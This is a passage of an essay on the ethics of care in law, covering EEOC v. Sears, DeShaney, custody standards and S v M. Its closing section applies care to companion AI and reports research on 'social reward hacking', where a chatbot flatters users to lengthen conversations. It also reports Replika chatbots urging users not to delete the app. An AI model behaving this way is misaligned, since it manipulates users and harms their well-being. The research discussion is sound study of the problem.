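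Between 1973 and 1980 women made up 61 per cent of the applicants for full-time sales work, but only 27 per cent of the people Sears hired for full-time commission jobs. On these figures, a man who applied was about four times as likely as a woman to get a commission job. The gap narrowed when the EEOC's statisticians allowed for age, education and experience, but much of it remained. The agency also submitted a Sears manual that described the ideal "Big Ticket Salesman" as a vigorous man who liked tools. Applicants took a test of vigour with questions about whether they had a low-pitched voice, swore often, or had boxed or played on a football team.

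Sears answered that women were less interested in these jobs. The feminist historian Rosalind Rosenberg, an expert witness for the company, testified that women cared more than men about the cooperative and social side of work, while competitive sport had prepared men for aggressive selling. The historian Alice Kessler-Harris testified for the EEOC that women's apparent preferences largely reflected the jobs employers were willing to give them. Women had taken well-paid work when it opened up, as it did in heavy industry during the Second World War.

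The trial lasted ten months, and the judge, John Nordberg, ruled for Sears in 1986. He found Rosenberg much more convincing and called the EEOC's assumption of equal interest "unfounded". The appeals court upheld his ruling. Judge Harlington Wood explained in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears, Roebuck & Company* (1988) that the court could reverse findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong. It let stand the findings that women were less interested in commission selling and less qualified for it. Judge Richard Cudahy dissented in part. He thought the majority had accepted the kind of stereotype that sex discrimination law was meant to combat.

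The decision also rested on weaknesses in the EEOC's evidence. The agency had called no individual woman to testify that Sears had turned her down unfairly, and Nordberg found many other faults in its statistics. Rosenberg's testimony described the history of women's work and did not depend on an ethic of care. But it shows how easily a description of women as cooperative and family-minded can be used to justify paying them less.

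Jaffee and Hyde's results would not have helped Sears much. If the company had wanted only the 2 or 3 per cent of people who reason least from care, a gap of 0.28 would have made men about twice as likely as women to qualify, not four times. Women and men may differ more in their interest in selling furnaces than in their moral reasoning, and Sears had staff surveys on that point. But this interest could not have been very fixed. By the EEOC's figures, women's share of full-time commission hires rose from 9.9 per cent in 1972 to 31.1 per cent in 1975, as the company tried harder to recruit them.

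Sears was one of several such cases. Early in the twentieth century, as DuBois told the audience at Buffalo, feminists themselves had campaigned for laws that limited women's working hours and kept them off night shifts, and these laws ended up closing jobs to women. In Canada, Stella Bliss had not worked long enough to qualify for maternity benefits, so she claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, which the law denied to women around the time they gave birth. According to Noonan, the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1979 that any inequality was created not by legislation "but by nature". The Court abandoned this view in another case ten years later.

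Bliss's case also shows why feminists could not ignore difference. A rule that ignored pregnancy would also have treated her badly if it required a woman in labour to be available for work. She needed a rule that took account of pregnancy without making her poorer for it.

### Three defences

Bender gave the fullest reply to the charge of essentialism. If feminists must divide women by race, then by class, then by age and so on, she argued in 1990, they will eventually be able to speak only about individuals. She thought women still had enough in common to act together, since most of them know what it is to have a lower status and to be responsible for looking after other people, even if they experience this in very different ways. Her example was the vote. Until 1920 the American constitution let states exclude women, whether they were rich or poor, Black or white. (Bender went too far in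 saying that no woman could vote in federal elections before then, because several western states already allowed it.)

This is a good answer to Harris on politics. A Black domestic worker and her white employer could campaign together for the vote without having the same experience of motherhood. But their common cause came from how the law treated them, which is no evidence that they reasoned alike. Bender also took MacKinnon's point about power seriously. She thought nobody could now establish whether power had created the differences between the sexes or the reverse, and that feminists should not wait to find out. Her weakest reply is to the danger that *Sears* illustrates. She insisted on presenting care as something learned from women's upbringing, and a company's lawyers could quote that as easily as her allies could.

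In *Caring for Justice*, West defended making general claims about women, broadly on the ground that feminists need them to describe the harms women suffer. Doctors can treat breast cancer as a women's disease although most women never get it and some men do. Similarly, a lawyer can say that forced pregnancy harms women without assuming that all women want children or feel the same about them.

The comparison supports West's work on particular harms, and it answers Harris on that point if the lawyer checks whether the harm takes different forms for different women. It does not support West's 1988 claim that women are essentially connected to others. A doctor who knows that a disease is more common in women does not thereby know what it is to be a woman. A list of harms also does not show that women reason differently from men, or prevent an employer from citing women's attachment to their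 families.

Tronto separated care from gender altogether. According to Menkel-Meadow, she traced an ethic based on sympathy to Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith, eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers who saw it as part of human nature. Later social and economic changes confined it to women and the home. Tronto found no consistent basis for a "women's morality", because its defenders derived it sometimes from being female, sometimes from being a mother and sometimes from a particular culture. She also thought people would take an ethic of care less seriously if they regarded it as women's business.

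Her approach meets more of the objections than the other two. It does not depend on women and men reasoning differently, and she does not claim to describe all women. If care is a human ethic, employers have less excuse for using it to steer women into badly paid jobs. She can also accept that powerless people have often understood care best, because they have done so much of it, and conclude that the powerful should do more.

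Menkel-Meadow agreed with Tronto's aim of separating care from women but thought she had failed to achieve it. She argued that people cannot do this by changing how they talk while women still do most of the caring. She wrote her review while her father was ill. Her brother, a doctor, cared for him with technical skill, while her mother fed and washed him. Her objection is important because an official who treats care as gender-neutral may overlook who is doing it. But it concerns the division of labour, and Tronto's point was about morality. A son has the same reason as a daughter to help a sick father, even if he is much less likely to do it.

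### Care without the claim about women

This evidence best supports the conclusion that women differ from men much more in how much caring they do than in how much they reason from an ethic of care. That removes most of the support for West's early theory that the law is as it is because male lawmakers built it around men's separateness. It also removes most of the support for the hope, raised by Menkel-Meadow in "Portia in a Different Voice", that women would change the practice of law simply by joining it. Appointing more women will probably not be enough to make judges pay more attention to needs and relationships, so people who want that will have to change the rules or the training.

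Most of the case for care does not depend on its being a women's ethic. Kittay's argument begins with the fact that everyone has been an infant. Tronto's four phases of care apply equally well to a male nurse. Bigan should have thrown the drowning Yania a rope regardless of what men or women think about it, and the Inter-American Court recognized that everyone has a right to care. Noddings called her book *A Feminine Approach to Ethics and Moral Education*, but in the 2013 edition she replaced "Feminine" with "Relational" and kept her basic account of caring.

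If care is not a women's ethic, care theorists can no longer argue, as Gilligan could, that psychologists had ignored half of humanity. That was a powerful reason to listen to Amy. They have to show instead that Amy noticed something important about Heinz's situation, as they would if Jake had said the same thing.

Lawmakers can also support carers without assuming that they are women. The US Family and Medical Leave Act gives men and women the same leave. William Hibbs, a Nevada state employee, took leave under the Act to look after his wife as she recovered from a car accident, and lost his job in a dispute over how much leave he had left. In 2003 the Supreme Court allowed him to sue the state. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that employers who expect only women to look after their families refuse leave to men, which pushes the work back onto women and makes employers less willing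 to hire them.

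## Whether care can decide legal cases

Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote the opinion in *DeShaney*, West's example of justice without care, fourteen years before he ruled for William Hibbs. Critics of care reply that compassion is too vague to have given him anything to apply in the next case. They add that a compassionate judge tends to favour the people whose suffering she happens to see.

### Joshua DeShaney

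Joshua's parents divorced when he was a baby, and his father, Randy, took him to live in Winnebago County, Wisconsin. The U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) sets out what the county knew. In January 1982 Randy's second wife told the police that he hit the boy. Social workers interviewed Randy, who denied it, and did not pursue the matter. A year later a hospital doctor suspected abuse, and a court placed Joshua in the hospital's temporary custody. Three days later, a team of doctors, social workers and lawyers decided that the evidence was too weak to keep him. Randy agreed to a plan that included preschool for Joshua and counselling for himself, and Joshua went home.

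Emergency room staff reported injuries twice more that year. A caseworker who visited every month saw wounds on Joshua's head and noticed that nobody had enrolled him in school. She wrote this down and did nothing else. On two later visits someone told her he was too ill to see her. In March 1984 Randy beat him into a coma. Joshua, who was four, survived with severe brain damage. The caseworker said she had known that "the phone would ring some day and Joshua would be dead".

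Joshua and his mother sued under the Due Process Clause, which bars a state from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Six of the nine justices rejected the claim, in four steps:

1. The clause limits what a state may do to people. It does not promise them safety from one another, which the framers left to elected legislatures.
2. Since the state owes the public no protective services, it is not liable for harm that such services would have prevented.
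3. The state does owe care to people it holds, such as prisoners, because it has stopped them looking after themselves. Knowing that someone is in danger, or offering to help, creates no such duty.
4. Joshua was in his father's custody. When the county sent him home, it left him no worse off than if it had never acted.

Rehnquist wrote that judges naturally felt sympathy for Joshua, but that his father had done the harm. He added that officials who took a child away too soon could expect the parent to sue them under the same clause. If the people of Wisconsin wanted to make officials liable for failures like this one, they could change the state's tort law.

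A judge who reasoned from care would start with what Joshua needed and who had taken responsibility for providing it. The judge could then use Tronto's phases of care to pinpoint the failure. Many people noticed the danger, and the department accepted responsibility for it. Care failed when the caseworker did not act on what she saw, and again when she left the house without seeing Joshua. This explains what went wrong better than Rehnquist's remark that officials "stood by and did nothing", but it does not yet explain why the Constitution should make the county pay.

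In his dissent, famous for the words "Poor Joshua!", Justice Harry Blackmun accused the majority of hiding behind a rigid distinction between action and inaction. He compared them with the judges who had returned escaped slaves to their owners and said the law left them no choice. Blackmun argued that earlier decisions had left the question open, so the justices could and should choose a "sympathetic" reading. West thought he was right to base the just outcome on compassion for the boy, and concluded that "justice, divorced from compassion is lethal", in a passage Manning quotes in *Care, Normativity and the Law*.

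Blackmun was right that the majority had a choice. But suppose the next caseworker has sixty families, and one of the children has a single bruise and a father with a plausible explanation. Compassion for the child is a reason to remove him, because he may be in danger, but also a reason to wait, because he may lose a good father. The caseworker must decide without knowing the outcome, which Blackmun already knew in Joshua's case.

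Justice William Brennan's dissent, which Blackmun joined, offered an argument she could use. Wisconsin law sent every report of child abuse to one department, so neighbours, doctors and police officers naturally felt that they had done their part once they had reported it. Brennan argued that a state abuses its power when it displaces other sources of help in this way and then ignores a danger it knows about. Under his rule, the county would not be liable for a careless mistake or for a caseworker's professional judgment, such as wrongly concluding, after examining a bruise, that the father was safe. It might be liable if the caseworker never opened the file.

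These limits largely answer a worry that MPR News' *The sad end of 'poor Joshua'* (2015) quotes from the columnist Ellen Goodman. She noted that if Joshua had won, citizens might have sued any firefighter, ambulance driver or social worker who failed to protect them. Brennan's dissent is also the better model for a care-based rule. The duty he proposed arises from a relationship in which a child depends on one department, yet a court can apply it without asking how much anyone cared. But he based it on precedents about prisoners and patients, and never appealed to an ethic of care.

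### Whose suffering does the judge see?

West knew that care could be unfair. West (1996), in *Justice and Care*, called care without justice a "tribal or animalistic partiality".

One of her examples shows why a judge in particular has to guard against it. In a Kurt Vonnegut story, a tyrant forces a prisoner to play chess with his own party as the pieces, and kills each person he captures. The prisoner can save the rest only by sacrificing his son, who is a pawn. His wife throws herself on the boy to stop her husband, though they will all die if he loses. West suggested that many readers find more moral worth in what the mother does than in the father's decision. Perhaps they do, but the mother is protecting her own child, a reason no judge has. A judge also has to answer to the mothers that the other people on the board presumably have.

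Judges who let sympathy guide them may also sympathise most with people like themselves. Manning sees this in *Moore v. Regents*, the case of the patient whose doctor made money from his cells. For several years John Moore flew from Seattle to Los Angeles to give blood, skin and other samples, because the doctor told him his health required it. The California judges worried about the liability of "innocent" researchers but showed little sympathy for Moore. Manning suggests that they could identify with doctors and scientists, who were their social equals, and did not want to identify with a man who had leukaemia.

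She calls this a failure of empathy. It could equally be described as empathy for the wrong party, which is what critics of care fear. Her criticism of the remedy is more persuasive. The court let Moore sue over what the doctor had hidden from him, but to win he would have had to show that both he and a reasonable patient would have refused the operation if they had known. A man with leukaemia would probably have agreed to it anyway. Manning cites a proposal by Caroline Forell and Anna Sortun for a new statutory claim, betrayal of trust, which would fit the injury much better. Attention to Moore's dependence on his doctor helps to show what the law lacked, and a legislature could then fill the gap with a rule that covers every patient, including those with whom judges do not sympathise.

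### Justice Kennedy's care

Manning's best examples of care in judging come from Justice Anthony Kennedy. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), he wrote the opinion striking down a law against gay sex. The case was about liberty, but he stressed that sex can be part of a lasting personal bond. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), he wrote the opinion striking down a federal law that refused to recognise same-sex marriages, and said the law humiliated the children these couples were raising. Manning sees an ethic of care in both opinions because Kennedy protected relationships as well as individual freedom.

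*Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) is a difficult case for the ethic of care. Kennedy's opinion upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion. He described in detail what the procedure does to the fetus, and wrote that some women come to regret an abortion and may suffer depression afterwards. These passages concern relationships and suffering, as the ethic of care does. Manning answers that Kennedy misapplied the ethic because he paid so much attention to the fetus that he lost sight of the women and their doctors, and because his claim about regret relied on an outdated picture of women as natural caregivers.

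Calling care "misapplied" does not defend it if the word means only that Manning dislikes the result. But her complaint about regret concerns a mistake that readers can recognise without taking any view on abortion. Kennedy admitted that the Court had no reliable data on how common such regret was, so he attributed a feeling to women without finding out whether they had it. That fails Tronto's test of responsiveness. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg also pointed out in her dissent that if women might be distressed to learn later what the procedure involved, doctors could tell them beforehand.

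Manning's complaint about the fetus is different because closer attention could not settle it. An opponent of abortion could reply that Manning herself has lost sight of the fetus, and the two would still disagree about who is owed care and how much. Kennedy could have left out the passage on regret, listened to hundreds of women and still upheld the ban. Manning would no doubt still object, but to his result. A critic can therefore tell careful care from careless care only where people agree about whose needs count.

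Held (2006) accepted in *The Ethics of Care* that kindly concern can turn into domination, and concluded that "we need an ethics of care, not just care itself". That is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks care is only a feeling. But a court would have to use the ethic to settle whether the woman or Congress decides, which is the kind of question constitutional rights are meant to answer.

Rights do not always decide cases well either. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Court had upheld a law much like the one in *Lawrence*, under the same clause of the Constitution. West, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, called such a decision a "refusal to care". A word as broad as "liberty" leaves judges plenty of room to follow their own sympathies. But once the Court had decided *Lawrence*, a couple in any state could rely on it, even before a judge who had no sympathy for them.

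### The best interests of the child

Family court judges already use a standard that works somewhat like the ethic of care. When parents separate and cannot agree on who should look after their daughter, most American courts ask what would be best for her. They look at the particular child and parents, and put her needs ahead of the parents' claims.

The law professor Robert Mnookin made the classic case against this standard. Mnookin (1975), in *Child-Custody Adjudication*, argued that it was indeterminate, which means that a judge can apply it conscientiously and still have no way of telling which answer is right. He treated custody as a problem of rational choice. For each possible arrangement *a*, the judge would have to list the outcomes *o* that might follow, estimate how likely each one was, and decide how good it would be for the child. She would then choose the arrangement with the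 highest total:

Value(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

Mnookin argued that judges in custody cases usually know neither how probable an outcome is nor how valuable it would be to the child. Psychologists cannot predict how a particular girl will turn out with each parent. Even if they could say for certain that she would be happier with one and better educated with the other, the judge would still have to decide which mattered more, and people do not agree about that.

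In *Child Custody Revisited*, Mnookin (2014) stood by both points almost forty years later. By then, many states had given judges lists of factors to consider, but the lists included nearly everything and did not rank the factors. He never thought judges really made these calculations. He feared that, without a clear standard, they would go by gut feeling and might not be able to explain it. He was also more worried about cases like Joshua's than about quarrels between parents, because such a loose standard lets social workers remove children from their homes too easily.

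Mnookin thought some cases were easy. If one home exposes a child to serious and immediate harm and the other does not, a judge can choose between them without a theory of human development. *DeShaney* shows that even in such cases someone has to recognise the danger in time. Loose standards also have a good general defence. As *Discretion, Rules, and Law* explains, legislators give judges discretion when they cannot write a rule that would guide them accurately, and families differ in more ways than any legislature can foresee.

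Experiments since then suggest that judges fill the gap with their own assumptions. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2021), in *Benevolent Sexism in Judges*, gave trial judges a hypothetical case about a parent who wanted to move away with a child. Some judges read about a mother and others about a father, with every other fact the same. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, 355 American and Canadian judges took part. They were more willing to let the mother move.

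The psychologist Andrea Miller, whose work the University of Illinois described in *Study* (2018), found that judges' ideas about the sexes influenced custody decisions as much as laypeople's did. Judges with more expertise in family law tended to be more biased. According to a summary by SPSP, a society for social psychologists, only 3 per cent of the judges gave the father more time with the child than the mother. That figure alone is weak evidence of bias, since the facts might have favoured the mother. But judges who believed more strongly in traditional gender roles made decisions that pushed women towards caregiving and men away from it, which supports Mnookin's point about values.

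These experiments show that a standard focused on one child's needs leaves room for a bias that the judge may not notice. They don't show that a firmer rule would be fairer, because none of them compared the best-interests standard with one. American courts once had a firmer rule, a preference for mothers, and it was deliberately biased. Bias is not limited to family law either, since Rachlinski and Wistrich also found that judges gave a woman less prison time than a man for the same threatening letter.

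Katharine Bartlett, a family law scholar, argues that decisions about a child's best interests will stay subjective and inconsistent unless the law gives explicit priority to past caretaking, according to the summary in Duke Law's *Abstracts and Papers*. A judge can find out who got up at night and who took the child to the dentist much more reliably than she can predict how happy the child will be at twenty. Such a rule also gives weight to the work that Kittay and Fineman thought lawyers overlooked. It would sometimes give the wrong answer, for instance when the parent who did most of the caring did it badly, so it needs an exception for unfit parents. Even so, it seems a better way to bring care into legal decisions than asking each judge to be caring.

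### A mother's sentence

South African judges have shown another way to limit the best-interests standard. The country's constitution makes a child's best interests "of paramount importance in every matter concerning the child". Read literally, this clause would prevent courts from jailing almost any parent.

The Constitutional Court dealt with this problem in the case of M, a single mother of three boys aged 16, 12 and 8. She had committed fraud while serving a suspended sentence for fraud, and again while on bail. After an appeal, the sum was about 19,000 rand. A magistrate had sentenced her to four years in prison, and the High Court changed the sentence so that she could be released after eight months. The magistrate had barely considered the boys, beyond satisfying herself that they would not be left homeless.

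Sachs (2007), in *S v M*, admitted that critics were right to call the best-interests standard indeterminate, but thought its flexibility was also its strength, since a fixed formula would ignore the child in front of the court. He did not leave it there. South African judges choose a sentence by weighing the crime, the offender and the interests of the community, and Sachs fitted the children into that method:

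- The court finds out whether the offender is a primary caregiver, meaning the person who lives with the child and does the everyday looking after. If prison is a possibility, it also finds out how prison would affect the child.
- If prison is clearly the right sentence, the offender goes to prison, but the court must consider whether it needs to arrange care for the children.
- If prison is clearly wrong, the court chooses another sentence with the children in mind.
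- If prison and a lighter sentence would both be proper, the children's interests become an important guide to choosing between them.

This ordering answers much of the partiality objection. A judge cannot free a violent offender just because her children are charming, and must give an unpleasant offender's children the same attention as M's.

Three reports on the family indicated that the boys relied on M for emotional security and that her main business would collapse without her. Sachs suspended the rest of her sentence and placed her under supervision for three years. She had to do ten hours of community service a week, go to counselling and repay the people she had cheated. He said the boys' needs would not have been enough on their own. It also mattered that M had apparently stayed honest for seven years and could repay her victims from her earnings, which she could hardly have done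 in prison.

Justice Tholie Madala accepted the same duties and read the same reports, but would have sent M to prison. He pointed out that relatives had offered to help with the boys and that M had already been given chances. The guidelines thus left the judges disagreeing only about whether M should serve perhaps five more months, and both had to explain what would happen to her sons.

The method also gives different results in different cases, for reasons a lawyer can explain to a client, and each decision has made the standard a little less vague. Sachs approved of how a court had handled an earlier case, *Howells*, in which a mother of three had defrauded her employer of about 100,000 rand and gambled most of it away. The court upheld her prison sentence and asked the welfare department to look after the children and keep them in touch with her. The next test was *S v S* (2011), which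 the Human Rights Law Centre discusses in *Consideration of the Rights of the Child in Sentencing of a Parent*. Mrs S, a married mother of two young children, had been convicted of forgery and fraud. The Constitutional Court upheld her prison sentence, largely because her husband lived with the children and could care for them.

### Where care needs rules

Care is safest in court as a guide to finding facts. A magistrate who asks who will cook for M's sons and get them to school learns how her imprisonment would affect them but can still send her to prison. Such questions take time, which busy lower courts lack. Sachs allowed for this by letting the magistrate ask the offender, without ordering a report in every case.

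Care can also help a court choose among lawful remedies once it has found someone liable or guilty, which is how Sachs used it. It can help define open standards such as "best interests" too, but the judge then needs to know which considerations take priority. The South African version is the better model because Sachs's guidelines rank them, which most American lists of factors do not.

Judges cannot use care alone to decide whose needs count, or how much one person must do for another to avoid liability. In *Carhart*, no amount of attention would have resolved the disagreement about the fetus. A caseworker also needs to know her duty before a child is hurt, much as a bystander needs to know whether he must attempt a rescue. Parents need some protection from the feelings of a judge who dislikes their manner.

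Legislators can do more with care than judges can, because they can consider all the children a rule would affect, including those whom an overcautious department might take from good homes. They could, for example, require a caseworker who has twice failed to see a child with reported injuries to come back the same day with a police officer. Someone who cared about Joshua might well write that rule, and a tired caseworker with sixty families could follow it.

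## The case for care as the standard for AI in close relationships

Legislators can foresee that a caseworker might leave a child with reported injuries unseen for weeks, and they can write a rule against it. It is harder to describe in advance how an AI system might fail someone who talks to it every night. Many people now treat such systems as friends, partners, therapists or helpers in daily life. Some use a companion chatbot, an AI system built or used for a continuing emotional or social relationship. Others start with a general assistant and gradually begin to confide in it.

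Developers of these systems have to choose an alignment target, the standard they want a system's conduct to meet. One possible target is compliance with the law. Several groups of researchers want a standard that draws on care, and the developer Anthropic has partly adopted one. They accept that AI systems should also obey the law, but a system could obey the law and still neglect or manipulate its user.

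### What rules miss

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has congestive heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A regulator might write separate rules for old, chronically ill and isolated people, and would have to decide which applies to this user. If the strictest rule applies, the user may lose most of the company they wanted. A healthy 40-year-old woman whose husband has just left her falls under none of these rules, although she may be at more risk this month than the older user.

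A regulator cannot easily sort good replies from bad ones by their wording, because the same sympathetic sentence may console one user and strengthen another's delusion. The system's role also matters. An article republished by Stuff, a South African technology site, describes a chatbot that changes the subject when someone says they feel depressed. That would be a clear failure in a friend, but it might be acceptable in a tutor. But users do not keep a system to one role. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues imagine a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins telling it about private troubles.

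Harm can also build up slowly. Suppose the widower starts talking to a companion chatbot in January. It remembers his wife's name, agrees with his opinions and answers at three in the morning. By May he has stopped going to his weekly card game because the chatbot is easier company than his friends. The whole transcript might not contain a single message that a rule should have forbidden. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who fell in love with an AI character without meaning to and "chatted for hours without breaks". One blogger's story cannot show how common this is, but it shows why a check on individual messages could miss it.

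Lawyers have ways of dealing with gradual harm such as harassment, which often consists of many acts that would each be trivial alone. But a victim of harassment usually knows that something is wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot tend to feel that things are going well, so a court or regulator that waits for a complaint may never get one.

Finally, a company can treat people badly without breaking the law. In February 2023, Luka removed features including erotic role-play from its companion chatbot, Replika, and some users grieved as though they had lost a friend or partner. Companies are generally free to change their products, much as Kohlberg's druggist was free to refuse credit. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika chatbots have also urged users not to delete the app. This may be as legal as a friend begging you not to leave, although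 some legislatures have begun to regulate companion chatbots.

### Responding to the situation

Xu and colleagues propose that developers and regulators look for vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable groups. A situation combines the user's condition, the topic, how the relationship is developing, and product features such as permanent memory. They describe five kinds, and one conversation may involve several.

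| Situation | How a kind reply can do harm | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Soothing someone delays a call for help | In an emergency, interrupt, say plainly that it is urgent and explain how to get help. With a long-term illness, give practical support without treating every chat as a crisis |
| Emotional | Endless reassurance increases the need for more | Acknowledge the feeling before giving advice, and limit the intensity and length of the exchange |
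| Cognitive | Agreement makes a false belief look confirmed | Take the distress seriously without endorsing the belief, and suggest ways to check it |
| Autonomy | Decisions gradually pass from the user to the system | Show the alternatives and help the user reason, without presenting one option as the caring one |
| Relational | The system takes the place of other people | Avoid endearments and claims of a special bond, encourage contact with others and never penalise the user for leaving |

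If the widower mentions that his ankles are swelling and he can no longer sleep lying flat, the system should stop consoling him and tell him to get medical help at once, because these can be signs of heart failure. If he says on another evening that nobody else understands him, it should answer warmly, without claiming to understand him better than his friends do, and perhaps ask about the card game.

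Groups still matter in this scheme, especially children. A child may learn odd lessons about friendship from thousands of chats, none of which would reveal the problem on its own. Xu and colleagues therefore let a user's age raise the starting level of protection. They write that "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do."

They also say the system should infer no more about a user than it needs to, let its assessments expire, allow the user to dispute them, and intervene only as far as the danger justifies. These limits are hard to combine with the relational part of the scheme. A system has to keep track of the widower for months to notice that he is withdrawing from his friends. It could store what he said without labelling him "dependent", but a record of everyone he has stopped seeing is sensitive even without a label.

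There is also a risk of paternalism. The widower may know that he prefers the chatbot to cards. Xu and colleagues want the system to treat his own account of his life as evidence, but they also hold that his apparent consent does not prove that a choice is really his. Staff in institutions told disabled residents similar things. Xu and colleagues concede a more immediate difficulty, that their requirements exceed what current systems reliably deliver.

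### A target that moves

Kirk and colleagues explain why training a system to give people what they want could go wrong in a long relationship. Developers usually give a system a goal, often by showing it what people prefer, and then have people judge whether it has met that goal. This works best if people's preferences and judgments stay much the same while they use the system. But a companion chatbot may change both what the widower wants and how he rates what he gets. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system with someone's goals while taking account of how the person and the system influence each other.

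They are particularly worried about "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, a system uses flattery or other social cues to get longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. If a developer rewards a chatbot for long conversations, it can earn the same reward by becoming more useful to the widower or by making him lonelier, even if nobody intends to make him lonelier.

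Kirk and colleagues want developers to face three conflicts within the user himself:

- What he wants now may differ from what would be good for him later.
- He may want advice from a system that is also shaping his preferences, which makes it harder to say which choices are his own.
- He may value the chatbot's company and also need other people.

They suggest designs that might help. A system could get a user to attempt a task before helping with it, offer evidence-based health advice to someone who asks for it, or point out a pattern in the relationship that the user would probably dislike if he noticed it.

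Kirk and colleagues base this mainly on psychological research into people's needs for competence, autonomy and connection, but their question is close to the one care theorists ask about a particular person's needs. They do not say how to weigh the widower's future against his present. They also rely on what users would endorse on reflection, and a relationship can change that too. After a year, he may sincerely say that he does not miss his friends. A partial answer is to ask him in January what he wants the chatbot to do if he begins to withdraw from them, and to let him change his mind later. His January answer may turn out to be wrong, but the chatbot will not have shaped it.

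### What the developer owes

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, stress that every relationship with an AI assistant involves a third party, the company that makes it. They ask whether the relationship benefits the user, leaves room for personal growth, respects autonomy and shows care. They apply the test of care to the developer because they think that if caring involves a feeling of concern, an assistant can only simulate it.

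Manzini and colleagues' best example is a blind or partially sighted woman who relies on an AI assistant to get around a city. She turns down a place on a support programme because the assistant already meets that need. If the company withdraws the assistant, she is left without either form of help. She could not have foreseen this, and the company may have had ordinary commercial reasons. Manzini and colleagues argue that a developer that lets people become so dependent takes on a responsibility to them. It should reduce the harm if it has to end the service, and ask users what they need. It should also work with experts who know how to meet those needs, or else not build the product. These duties correspond closely to Tronto's responsibility, attentiveness, responsiveness and competence.

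They also say that developers should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by having them say they missed the user. Therapists, who are friendly but keep some distance, might be a better model. People normally restrain each other with disappointment, anger or the threat of ending a friendship, but none of these can hurt an assistant, so the user needs some power over the company.

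This proposal is the easiest so far to check. An outsider can find out whether a company has a plan for closing its service much more easily than whether its chatbot is responding well to a widower's grief. For the same reason, a legislator could turn part of the proposal into a rule, such as a minimum notice period. Care would be the reason for the rule, and the company would know what it had to do.

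### Civic AI and the scam advertisements

The proposal with the most direct debt to Tronto is Civic AI, which Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, developed with Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford. Their "6-Pack of Care" takes its first five principles from Tronto's phases of care and adds a sixth. In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang turned them into practical tests, roughly as follows:

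1. **Attentiveness.** What do the people closest to the problem see that institutions miss?
2. **Responsibility.** Who is accountable, and what happens if they fail?
3. **Competence.** Can people check how the system works, and does it fail in small ways instead of large ones?
4. **Responsiveness.** Can people whom it harms contest the result and force a repair?
5. **Solidarity.** Does it use open standards, and are people free to leave it?
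6. **Symbiosis.** Can it hand over its work, retire or shut down?

Tang compares a good system to a *kami*, a spirit in Japanese tradition that belongs to one river or grove and does not try to rule the forest. A school and a clinic would each have its own assistant, which its users could inspect and replace. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the approach as a complement to existing work on alignment, including technical safeguards.

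The main example is Taiwan's response to a surge of scam advertisements in 2024, many of which used AI-generated faces and voices of trusted public figures. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people and chose 447 by lottery to reflect the population. The participants met online in 44 small groups, where AI tools transcribed the discussions and identified points of agreement. Eighty-five per cent endorsed the main recommendations, and the rest said they could live with them. Tang reports that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year, and credits the fall to giving people a voice. But in July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required platforms to verify advertisers and made them liable for some losses. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall came from listening to citizens and how much from enforcing the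 law they helped to shape.

This example concerns a community rather than an intimate relationship, which makes a large difference. People who lost money to a fake advertisement knew afterwards that someone had robbed them, but the widower does not feel robbed. A citizens' panel could decide whether companion chatbots may say they missed their users, but not how much this man should rely on one. The last three principles transfer best, namely that he should be able to contest how the system treats him, move to another service and switch the system off.

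### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its AI model Claude, describing the character and conduct it wants the model to have. In it, the company mostly favors good judgment over strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. But rules work badly in unforeseen situations. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to act from "genuine care", with enough practical wisdom to apply it well.

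Anthropic feared, for example, that training Claude always to recommend professional help when a user raised an emotional subject, even if this did the person no good, might teach it a broader lesson, that protecting itself mattered more than meeting the person's needs.

Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes, without flattering or lecturing them. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, so that kind of reliance is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it, but should also show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic hopes people will return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it is good for them and not because they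 feel compelled to.

Anthropic thinks firm rules are better when mistakes would be very harmful, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. It set a few absolute limits for Claude, such as never helping to make biological weapons. It also listed some protections for users that businesses building products on Claude cannot remove. For example, Claude should direct people to emergency services if a life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

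These criteria arguably support more rules for AI companions than Anthropic adopted. A mistake with a suicidal user can be fatal, and Xu and colleagues doubt that current systems can reliably judge the situations they are in. The constitution also sets out what one company wants, and that company can rewrite it. Anthropic said at publication that it expected to change the document in important ways. The widower can complain if Claude makes him more dependent, but the constitution gives him no right to a remedy.

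### A carer who is not there

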